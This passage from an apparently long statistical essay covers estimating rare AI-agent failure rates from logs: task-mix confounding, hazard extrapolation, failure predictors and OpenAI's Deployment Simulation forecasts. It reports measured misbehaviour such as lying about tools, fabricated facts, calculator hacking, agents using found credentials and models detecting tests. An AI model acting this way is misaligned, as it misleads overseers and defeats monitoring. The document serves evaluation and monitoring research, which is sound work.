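The estimate for the logged mix is exact, as it always is with complete runs and raw counts, but only because two errors cancel. The model attributes about seven failures to coding instead of 0.9, and about four to system administration instead of ten. Checking the model against the overall failure rate will not reveal these errors.

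In the pooled model, system administration is five times as dangerous as coding because agents meet refusals five times as often there, but it is really a hundred times as dangerous. A company that used the pooled estimates to decide which runs need a human's approval would spend far too much of its reviewers' time on coding.

For the half-and-half target mix, the direct average of the old log is 0.00109, which is 4.6 times too low and even further off than the pooled model's estimate. The true rate rises for two reasons. Refusals become about 2.1 times as common, because more of the runs are system administration. The average refusal also becomes about 2.2 times as dangerous, because five in six refusals come from system administration, up from about one in three in the old log. The pooled model accounts for the extra refusals but not the extra danger. If the two tasks also shared the "working"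 state, the pooled model would account for neither and would give 0.00109 for any target mix.

This can be written as a formula. Let r be the chance that a run in the target mix reaches the shared state, and h(g) the chance that a run of task g fails from there. Let w(g) be task g's share of the visits to that state in the log, and v(g) its share in the target mix. Then

pooled estimate − true rate = r × Σ (w(g) − v(g)) h(g)

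The error is zero if every task has the same h, or if the visits come from the same mix of tasks in both places. Having the same mix of runs doesn't guarantee the same mix of visits. Two deployments can have the same share of system administration runs but different shares of system administration among their refusals, for instance if one company gives its agents fewer permissions for that work.

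### Precision and bias have the same source

Pooling refusals made the data analysis estimate far more precise because it used outcomes from other tasks. Using those outcomes can also bias the estimate, and in the running example all of the bias arises because the other tasks have different risks.

More data makes the bias harder to notice. In a log of 100,000 runs, the standard error of the pooled estimate for coding would be only about 10% of the estimate, and a typical 95% interval would run from 63 to 93 failures per 100,000 runs, although the true rate is 10. A direct average of the 90,000 coding runs would have a relative standard error of 33%, but it would be unbiased.

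Leskelä and Dreveton (2026), in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*, prove a general result of this kind. They pool the moves from M sequences of T moves each, where every sequence may have its own transition probabilities, and compare the result with the transition matrix the analyst wants. If there are K states and the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

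error ≤ C₁ √(K log(4K/ε)/(πMT)) + C₂ min(Δ₁/π, Δ₂)

Here π is the long-run share of time in the least visited state, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Δ₁ is the average difference between a sequence's transition matrix and the desired one, and Δ₂ is the largest difference. The square-root term shrinks as the data grow, but the other term does not, because it measures how different the sequences are.

Dividing Δ₁ by π accounts for the possibility that a few unusual sequences supply most of the visits to a rare state. System administration, for example, makes up 10% of the runs but 36% of the refusals. The theorem does not strictly apply to agent logs, because it assumes sequences that could keep moving among all the states forever, and agent runs end. It also bounds the absolute error, and such a bound is of little use for a probability as small as 0.001.

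Pooling can still be the better choice for a task with very few runs. Suppose the log also contains 100 data analysis runs, 10 of which meet a refusal, and that these refusals are as dangerous as those in system administration. The true rate is then 0.002 and the pooled estimate is about 0.0008. Including both bias and chance variation, the pooled estimate's typical error is about 63% of the true rate, compared with about 220% for a direct average of the 100 runs. If refusals in data analysis are as harmless as those in coding, the pooled estimate is nearly eight times too high, and neither method is useful. These ten refusals are too few to tell the two cases apart.

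### States that look dangerous

Besides giving wrong rates for tasks, the pooled model can give a wrong impression of how a state affects risk. Suppose 80% of system administration runs and 5% of coding runs pass through the state "asked for approval", in which the agent checks with a human. Suppose also that asking doesn't change the risk within either task.

Of the 10,000 runs, 1,250 would ask for approval and about eight of them would fail, a rate of 0.0064. Among the other 8,750 runs, about three would fail, a rate of 0.0003. Runs that ask for approval would fail about twenty times as often as runs that don't, purely because most of them are system administration. Even if asking halved the risk in both tasks, runs that ask would still fail about ten times as often as the others. Someone who concluded from the pooled figures that asking causes failures might discourage the agent from asking.

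A monitor could still use the same figures. If it has no information about the task, a request for approval is evidence that the run is system administration, and so a reason to watch it more closely. But it would be a mistake to infer that the request makes the run more dangerous, or that the same failure rate would hold in a deployment where coding agents also ask for approval. The pooled model by Dhodapkar and Pishori, in which "mild" steps looked more dangerous than "critical" ones, had a similar flaw.

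Comparing steps by their position in a run can be misleading in the same way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines how often an error in one step of a language model's written reasoning carries through to the answer. Overall, late errors carried through least often (22.5%). But among errors with three or four steps remaining, late errors carried through most often, at 30.6%, compared with 23.1% for errors in the middle.

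The paper attributes the reversal, in which late steps looked risky, mainly to the difficulty of the tasks they came from. A late step with only three or four steps left must belong to a short chain of reasoning, and in this dataset short chains came disproportionately from BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. In that group, errors carried through 38.1% of the time for BBH and 4.8% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

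### Extrapolating to longer runs

Analysts often want to know the risk of failure in runs longer than most in the log. A natural method is to estimate the hazard, the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail on its next step, and assume it stays constant. If the hazard is h, the chance of failure within n steps is then 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

This goes wrong when tasks have different hazards. Take a new example with much higher risks, in which half the runs have a hazard of 0.0001 per step and half have a hazard of 0.01. The average hazard at the start is 0.00505. If it stayed constant, 92% of runs would fail by step 500. In fact only 52% would:

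0.5 × (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) = 0.52

The risky runs fail early, so the runs that remain are increasingly the safe ones.

| Steps completed | Risky runs among those remaining | Average hazard on the next step | Runs failed so far | Prediction from a constant 0.00505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.0048 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.0028 | 32% | 40% |
| 200 | 12% | 0.0013 | 44% | 64% |
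| 500 | 0.7% | 0.0002 | 52% | 92% |

The average hazard falls by a factor of about thirty, although no individual run becomes safer. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that agents become less likely to fail once they have survived the first hundred steps.

Estimating the hazard from all the steps, instead of only the early ones, just moves the error to other run lengths. Dividing all the failures in the first 500 steps by all the steps taken gives a hazard of 0.0018. At that rate, 59% of runs would fail by step 500, which is fairly close to the true figure. But 1.8% would fail by step 10, when the true figure is 4.8%, and 97% would fail by step 2,000, when the true figure is 59%.

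When a failure is very rare, too few risky runs fail to change the mix of tasks much. If both hazards were a thousand times smaller, the constant-hazard calculation and the true calculation would both give a failure probability of about 0.25% by step 500. The estimate can still be wrong if the long runs come from different tasks than the short ones. If every safe run finished by step 50 and only the risky ones continued, the hazard after step 50 would be about twice the average from the earlier steps, however rare the failure.

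### Ord's constant-hazard model

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, applies a constant hazard to ordinary failures, in which the agent does not complete its task. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that tests how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's length by how long a human needs to do it, so Ord's hazard is the chance of failure per minute of the time a human would need, not per logged step.

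If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is e^(−λt). Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life, because ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

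Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Ord noted that this could be an artefact of combining people with different abilities, even if each person had a constant hazard. The same argument applies to combining tasks of different difficulty.

Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had fitted Weibull curves, in which the chance of success is e^(−(t/s)^k) and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls with time if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, so Ord concluded that an agent's hazard declines during a task.

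*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow. METR's data don't include the same task at two different lengths. Tasks that each have a constant hazard can together produce a curve with a declining hazard, as in the table above. Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard within every task but difficulty that varied between tasks, fitted a Weibull curve, and got a k of 0.53.

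Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt). This is also the chance that one run succeeds at an equally difficult task twice as long. The two chances remain equal when averaged over tasks, provided that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty. In the example with two hazards, 48% of single runs complete 500 steps without failing. Two runs of the same task both do so 45% of the time, which is also how often a single run completes 1,000 steps. If all tasks had the same hazard, both runs would complete 500 steps only 23% of the time.

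If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In Zhao's Weibull model, the two chances are equal when the single run's task is 2^(1/k) times as long, so the hazard falls within tasks if 1/k is above one and rises if it is below one. Zhao estimated 1/k from METR's public data, and no AI model's 95% interval was entirely above one in any of the main analyses.

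The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. In METR's older data release, all five of the strongest models had intervals entirely below one. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest did in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The estimates also assume that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even a true value below one might only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need.

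For rare failures, Ord's warning about extrapolation is at least as important as whether the hazard rises or falls. The Weibull curve and the curve that METR uses fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Data from the middle of a curve aren't enough to determine the task length at which an agent would fail 1% of the time, let alone 0.01%.

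### When longer runs fail more often

Analysts also often treat a long run as a warning sign. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of three coding agents were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. An analyst might reasonably conclude that a run becomes more likely to fail the longer it continues.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents each attempted the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful runs, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, so the failed runs could have been longer simply because they came from harder tasks.

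They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. This time the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for the failed runs. The pattern held in 63% of the tasks.

The reversal doesn't show that extra steps help, because comparing agents on the same task replaces differences in difficulty with differences between agents. In these data, the agents that read more code before their first edit and spent more of their steps on testing tended to succeed more often, and both habits probably make runs longer. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Mehtiyev and Assunção could not hold both the agent and the task fixed.

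### How much a predictor learns from the task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, examined whether programs that predict failure detect something about the run or mostly recognise difficult tasks. They held the model and the task fixed by using data in which the same model attempted the same task several times. The table shows their three main collections of runs.

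| Source | Runs | Tasks | Models | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 83% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 52% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 58% |

SWE-agent and SWE-rebench contain coding tasks, while LiveClawBench covers ten domains. In a fourth collection, two models each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times.

The standard score for such predictors is AUROC, which compares the risk scores of pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split these pairs into those with the same model and task and those that differ in one or both:

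AUROC = w × (score on pairs with the same model and task) + (1 − w) × (score on all other pairs)

Here w is the share of pairs of runs with the same model and task. It was at most 0.07% in the collections with a reported value, so at least 99.93% of the comparisons were between runs that differed in task, model or both.

In one example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, uses no information about what happens in the run. The ten failed runs and ten successful runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the remaining 18 are ties between runs of the same task, which count as half. Its AUROC is 0.90 across both tasks but 0.5 within each task, which is no better than guessing.

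A predictor of this kind had an AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on the SWE-rebench runs, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Rare failures can produce the same pattern. In the running example, a predictor based only on whether a run was coding or system administration would have an AUROC of about 0.91.

Predictors that used turns from the run performed much worse within tasks than overall. On SWE-agent, a predictor trained on the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.686 overall but 0.543 within tasks. With twenty turns, the AUROC within tasks rose to 0.653. On SWE-rebench, the AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while the overall AUROC was about 0.66. The signal was generally stronger for weaker models.

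Differences in task difficulty could also account for much of the AUROC of 0.941 that Cho and colleagues reported for customer service runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not separate that score into between-task and within-task parts, but they calculated that, on the same benchmark, ranking runs by how often each model failed each task would give an AUROC between 0.941 and 0.976, depending on the domain. They also rebuilt the method and applied it to SWE-agent, where it had an AUROC of 0.565 after one turn, but only 0.507 within tasks.

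Run length was no better a predictor than other early signals. In the fourth collection, a predictor that used only the length of the run so far had an AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks over the first ten turns. This suggests that length early in a run gives a monitor almost no information about that individual run. The result does not contradict the finding by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who measured final length.

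Runs of the same model on the same task can still have different results. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) covers 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model and task combinations with three runs, 78% had the same result in all three. In the other 515, the model both succeeded and failed, so Lee could directly compare its successful and failed runs on the same task.

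The successful runs used sets of tools slightly more similar to those in other models' successful runs than the failed runs did, by 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The difference was not detectable in the first half of a run and appeared only by the three-quarter mark. Lee describes an unusual choice of tools as a cause of failure. Fixing the task and the model rules out confounding by either, but the unusual choice could still be a symptom of an earlier mistake.

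Both studies concern common failures, such as not completing the task, rather than rare unauthorised actions. Their design would be hard to use for rare failures because it needs tasks on which some attempts fail and others don't. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, then r attempts include both outcomes with probability 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For ten attempts, this is 9.6% when q is 0.01 and 0.1% when q is 0.0001. Evaluators who ran an agent ten times on each of a thousand coding tasks, all with a failure rate of 0.0001, could therefore expect about one task with both outcomes.

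## Adjustments when each run's task is recorded

When the log records each run's task, the analyst can estimate a failure rate for each task and combine those rates to estimate the overall failure rate for any mix of those tasks. The next section covers how to infer missing task labels. The calculations below use one log from the running example, with one failure in 9,000 coding runs and ten failures in 1,000 system administration runs.

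### Standardisation

Standardisation averages the tasks' failure rates using their shares of the target mix. If t(g) is task g's share of the target mix, and the log contains k(g) failures in n(g) runs of that task, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ t(g) k(g)/n(g)

For the half-and-half mix, this log gives 0.5 × 1/9,000 + 0.5 × 10/1,000 = 0.00506. Over many logs the estimates average to 0.00505, the true rate. The variance is

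Σ t(g)² p(g)(1 − p(g))/n(g)

where p(g) is the task's true rate. The standard error is therefore about 0.0016, a relative error of 31%. Nearly all of it comes from the 1,000 system administration runs, so even a million more coding runs would hardly improve the estimate.

A normal interval is a poor choice here too, because there are so few failures. One alternative is to give each task's failure rate a Jeffreys prior, draw many pairs of rates from the two posterior distributions, and average each pair using the target shares as weights. The middle 95% of these averages runs from roughly 0.0027 to 0.0089.

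That interval treats the target mix as known, but next month's mix is usually a forecast. Each extra percentage point of system administration adds about 0.0001 to the overall rate. If system administration could make up 40% to 60% of the runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.0041 to 0.0060, however large the log. An analyst who has the rate for each task can easily report the overall rate for several plausible mixes.

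### Weighting each run

The analyst can instead keep the runs in one pool and give each a weight equal to its task's target share divided by its logged share. In the example, each coding run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each system administration run gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs:

(1 × 0.56 + 10 × 5)/10,000 = 0.00506

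This is algebraically identical to the standardised estimate because the weights use the logged shares, n(g)/n. Weighting becomes more useful when the analyst wants to match the target on many features, such as the task, the customer and the tools available. Most combinations of features then have too few runs to estimate a separate failure rate for each, but a statistical model can still estimate the weights.

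Unequal weights waste some of the data. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ² = 10,000²/(9,000 × 0.56² + 1,000 × 5²) ≈ 3,600

(The calculation uses the unrounded weights.) In principle, the weighted log is as informative as 3,600 runs drawn directly from the target mix.

The effective sample size can be too high for rare failures, because it assumes that a run's chance of failure is unrelated to its weight. Here the failures occur in the runs with large weights. The log gives a standard error of 0.0016, which a direct average would reach with only about 2,000 runs from the half-and-half mix. The number of failures and their weights are a better guide to the estimate's precision.

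### Overlap

Both methods need overlap, which means that every kind of task in the target mix occurs often enough in the log. How often is enough depends on both the failure rate and the number of runs. If only 20 of the 10,000 runs were system administration, each would have a weight of 250, and the effective sample size would be about 80.

About 82% of such logs would contain no system administration failures. The estimate for the half-and-half mix would then come entirely from coding and average 0.00005, a hundredth of the true rate. A single failure among the 20 system administration runs would raise the estimate to about 0.025, five times the true rate. The estimates are still right on average, but any individual estimate is likely to be far from the true rate.

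Analysts often cap large weights to stop a few runs from dominating. This makes the estimate steadier, but it also changes the target mix. With a cap of 50, the 20 system administration runs would have a sixth of the total weight instead of half, so the estimate would no longer be for the intended deployment.

The log may also contain no runs of a task in the target mix. Suppose next month's runs will be 40% coding, 40% system administration and 20% database migration, a task the agent has never done.

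| Task | Share of target mix | Runs in log | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 40% | 9,000 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| System administration | 40% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Database migration | 20% | 0 | None possible | Between 0 and 0.2 |

The log can't narrow that last range. A weighted estimate still produces a number, but that number depends on whether the code divides by the number of runs or by the total weight, which is now 8,000 instead of 10,000. Dividing by the number of runs gives 0.0040, which assumes that migrations never fail. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.0051, which assumes that they fail as often as the other tasks do on average. The data don't support either assumption.

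It is better to report the rate for the covered tasks (0.0051), their share of the target mix (80%), and the overall rate under stated assumptions about the rest. If migrations fail as often as system administration runs, the overall rate is about 0.006. If they fail ten times as often as those runs, it is about 0.024. If that range is too wide to act on, new migration runs are needed, because no adjustment can make up for the missing data.

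### When the recorded task is too coarse

Standardisation also assumes that the failure rate within each task is the same in the log and in the target deployment. Suppose that 80% of the logged system administration runs are routine, with a failure rate of 0.002, and 20% involve live customer servers, with a rate of 0.042. Their average rate is the 0.01 used earlier. If next month's system administration runs are split evenly between the two kinds, that average rises to 0.022, and the overall rate for the half-and-half mix of tasks is about 0.011. Standardising by the recorded task would still give 0.005.

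Even small differences between requests can greatly change the failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote 25 rewordings of harmful queries. The rewordings kept the meaning but shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The experiment covers only single answers to harmful requests, so agents doing ordinary work may be less sensitive to such differences. However, tasks that share a label such as "system administration" differ far more than rewordings of the same query.

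Finer task labels reduce this problem but leave fewer runs per label. A useful check is to standardise with coarse labels, then finer ones, and see whether the estimate moves by more than its standard error. If it does, the coarse labels probably missed a difference in the task mix.

### Separate transition tables

For a transition model, the simplest adjustment is to fit a separate table for each task, calculate each task's failure rate from its table, and average the rates, weighted by the target shares. This removes the bias from pooling refusals across tasks. In the example log, the chance of moving from "access denied" to failure becomes 1/900 for coding and 10/500 for system administration.

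However, using a separate table for each task also removes the advantage of a transition model. With complete runs and raw counts, each table reproduces its task's direct average, so the final estimate is again 0.00506 with the same standard error. Separate tables still help with runs that a limit cut short. But to gain precision, the model has to share some data between tasks, which is safe only in states where the task makes no further difference.

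The analyst can test this one state at a time, by asking whether the task still helps to predict the next step once the state is known. Let N_g(i,j) be the number of moves from state i to state j in runs of task g, P̂_g(i,j) the proportion of that task's moves out of i that went to j, and P̂(i,j) the same proportion for all tasks together. The test statistic is

G(i) = 2 Σ_g Σⱼ N_g(i,j) ln(P̂_g(i,j)/P̂(i,j))

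If the task makes no difference, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (number of tasks − 1) × (number of exits − 1) degrees of freedom. For "access denied", G is 14.9, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The approximation is rough when one of the counts is a single failure, but Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on it and gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so the two tasks need separate probabilities here.

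A high p-value is much weaker evidence for pooling. If the log had contained only two failures after refusals, both in system administration, the p-value would have been about 13%, even though the true probabilities differ twentyfold. When failures are this rare, the test often misses differences that matter, so the analyst also needs a reason to think the task is irrelevant.

Sometimes a better choice of states provides one. Suppose the danger after a refusal depends on whether the agent finds someone else's credential, which happens after 1% of refusals in coding and 20% in system administration. In either task, an agent that has found a credential uses it 10% of the time. The chances of failure are then the same as before, 0.001 and 0.02. If the analyst adds a state called "credential found", only the chance of reaching that state after a refusal differs by task.

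The log would contain about 109 visits to the new state, nine from coding and 100 from system administration. Pooling them gives a relative error of about 45% for the coding failure rate, compared with 105% for a direct average, and introduces no bias. Nine coding visits are far too few to confirm that agents behave alike in that state on both tasks. Pooling has to be justified by reading the runs to see whether agents reason about a found credential in the same way regardless of their task.

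### Partial pooling

Between separate and pooled tables lies shrinkage, which pulls each task's estimate towards the pooled value, and pulls harder when the task has little data. The analyst treats the pooled value as a prior worth a chosen number of visits. For coding, with one failure in 900 refusals and a prior worth 100 visits at the pooled 0.0078, the estimate is

(1 + 100 × 0.0078)/(900 + 100) = 0.0018

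The unpooled estimate is 0.0011 and the true value is 0.001. For system administration, the same prior gives (10 + 0.78)/600 = 0.018, slightly below the true 0.02. The table shows how much the estimates depend on the weight of the prior.

| Weight of the prior, in visits | Coding: chance of failing from "access denied" | System administration: the same | Failure rate in the half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
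| 0 (separate tables) | 0.0011 | 0.020 | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.020 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.012 | 0.0032 |
| Unlimited (one pooled table) | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0023 |

The weight depends on how much the analyst expects the tasks' true probabilities to differ. If they vary around an average m with variance V, the matching beta prior has a weight of m(1 − m)/V − 1 visits. A weight of 100 at an average of 0.0078 therefore means that the tasks' probabilities typically differ from the average by about 0.009. With thirty tasks, the analyst can estimate V from the log, an approach known as empirical Bayes. Two tasks are too few for this, so the analyst has to choose a weight and try others.

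Shrinkage doesn't improve the estimate for every task. In the running example, a weight of 100 reduces the typical error for system administration from 31% to 28% of the true value, but increases it for coding from 105% to 117%, because coding's failure rate is so far from the average.

The benefit is much larger for a task like data analysis, with only ten refusals. If those refusals are as dangerous as the ones in system administration, the typical error falls from 221% to 59%. If they are as harmless as the ones in coding, the shrunken estimate is about seven times too high on average. The prior carries as much weight as 100 refusals, so with only ten observed, the estimate mostly reflects the prior, and anyone reporting it should say so.

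### Combining an outcome model with weights

A third approach uses a model to predict each run's chance of failure, then uses weighted runs from the log to correct the model's mistakes. Let x stand for what is known about a run before it starts, such as its task, m(x) for the model's predicted chance of failure, and w(x) for the run's weight. Let Yᵢ be 1 if logged run i failed and 0 if it did not. The estimate is

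p̂ = (average of m(x) over the target mix) + (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ))

The first term is the model's prediction alone. The second is a weighted average of its prediction errors.

Take the pooled transition model, whose predictions are badly wrong for both tasks: 0.00078 for coding and 0.0039 for system administration. Its prediction for the half-and-half mix is 0.00234. In the log, the model expects about 7.0 coding failures where there was one, and 3.9 system administration failures where there were ten. The correction is

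(0.56 × (1 − 7.0) + 5 × (10 − 3.9))/10,000 = 0.0027

Adding this to 0.00234 gives 0.0051, the same as standardisation, so the correct weights have fully offset the model's error. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate if the model has the right failure rate for each task, because its errors then average out to zero within each task. If the model and the weights are both wrong, the estimate can be biased. With the pooled model and a weight of 1 for every run, for example, it stays at about 0.0023.

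Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. It is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true rate as the log grows, if either the model or the weights are right. With two recorded tasks, it adds nothing to standardisation. It becomes useful when x includes many features or the full text of the request, because the analyst must then estimate both the model and the weights. A common case is a new customer whose requests are available but whose runs nobody has checked for failures. The analyst can average the model's predictions over those requests and correct them with the older, checked log.

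Rare failures weaken the method in two ways. The correction relies on a handful of failed runs, so one failure with a weight of 250 in a log of 10,000 runs moves the estimate by 0.025. A flexible model can also memorise the eleven failures in the log, which makes its errors on them look like zero and removes the correction. Analysts can avoid this second problem by fitting the model on one half of the runs, calculating the correction on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The method can't make up for a lack of overlap, because the model's errors on a task can't be measured without logged runs of that task.

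### Events during the run

The adjustments above use only facts settled before the run began. Adjusting for later events, such as whether the agent met a refusal or how many steps it took, is a mistake when estimating the task's total effect, which is all the difference the task makes to the chance of failure by any route. This is true even though both events predict failure.

System administration runs fail a hundred times as often as coding runs. If the analyst compares only runs that met a refusal, the ratio falls to twenty, because the comparison ignores that system administration runs also meet refusals more often. The error is more serious in a forecast. If the analyst assumes that 14% of runs meet a refusal in either task, as in the log as a whole, the estimated failure rates are 0.00014 for coding and 0.0028 for system administration. The estimate for a half-and-half mix is then 0.0015,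 less than a third of the true rate.

The same error can hide an improvement in the agent. Suppose a new version checks its permissions before acting, so it gets half as many refusals, but it is just as likely as the old version to fail after a refusal. Its failure rate is half the old rate, but a comparison that adjusts for refusals would find no difference.

Selecting runs by a later event can also create differences between tasks that the full log doesn't have. Suppose half the runs of each task use a restricted account. In coding, 18% of restricted runs and 2% of unrestricted runs meet a refusal, while in system administration half of each kind do. Among runs with a refusal, restricted accounts then make up 90% in coding but 50% in system administration, so any difference in failure rates between the two tasks may partly reflect the type of account.

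A transition model uses events during the run without this error, because it estimates both how often each task reaches "access denied" and what happens next.

### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator who can choose the test cases can avoid reweighting by drawing them from the target mix. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method behind the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, does this with real conversations. The team picks user messages uniformly at random from an older model's deployment and has the new model answer them. Automated graders based on GPT-5 then check only the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same graders check its real traffic, so the team can compare each forecast with a measured rate.

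The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore apply to chat, and the unit of analysis is a single response rather than a run.

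The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, and a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. However, the categories range from a few cases per 100,000 responses to several hundred, so any method that gets each category's rate roughly right would have a high correlation.

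A harder test is whether the simulation predicts the new model's behavior better than assuming it will misbehave as often as the old one. The table gives four of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast from simulation | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
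| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, an increase no one could have predicted from the old rate. But it was much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Across all 20 categories, the median error calculated from the published rates is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

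The registered test, which compared how well each set of forecasts fitted the actual counts, showed no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These were 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and 3 of the 9 where it had stayed about the same. Developers most want to know about the larger changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

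The other comparison was with "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These are useful for stress tests, but the mix is deliberately skewed, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. To make forecasts from these error rates, Williams and colleagues used data from three earlier models to fit a line for each category, relating results on challenging prompts to actual rates.

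The simulation was closer to the truth in 6 of the 9 categories that had challenging prompts. The test gave p = 0.047, but only after the team had corrected a mistake in the forecasts for challenging prompts. The team found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, so the paper does not count the result as confirmatory.

For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model failed on any of the challenging prompts in that category, so they predicted no change, which the comparison counts as wrong. Without that category, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

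### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated errors due to the mix of conversations from errors due to the artificial setting. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment, which guaranteed the right mix, so any difference from the actual rates had to come from the setting. To isolate the effect of the mix, they then compared these results with GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from the GPT-5.2 deployment.

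The largest errors, including the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, came mainly from the setting. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest error from the mix would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was generating responses with different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

A factor of 2.5 between two consecutive chat models is still considerable, and the mix could change more when a product gains new tools or users. Rates also varied from week to week within a deployment, often by more than they changed between deployments, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. If a developer expects a specific change, such as twice as many coding requests, it could weight the replayed conversations as described above.

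Replaying conversations does not solve the problem of sample size. OpenAI puts the lower limit of the method at about one case in 200,000 messages. The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. The team assumed that its audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding none rules out new kinds with rates above 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000, but only if the audit never missed a case.

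### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A test with the right mix of tasks can still give the wrong rate if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of traditional evaluations. Explicit reasoning about being tested for alignment was rare in real use (0.018%) and simulation (0.007%), but appeared in 26.8% of responses in a set of tests for scheming.

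Replaying another company's conversations may work less well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether the model that originally wrote a conversation affects how much it looks like a test to a judge. Models replaced up to nine of the last messages in about 30 conversations from each of six sources, then judged the results. Conversations that began with Claude models still got different scores from those that began with GPT or Gemini models, whichever family was judging. The paper recommends using conversations from the judge's own model family, or from one with similar scores. OpenAI's study did this, which may partly explain why its simulated and real conversations looked so alike.

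### Agents with tools

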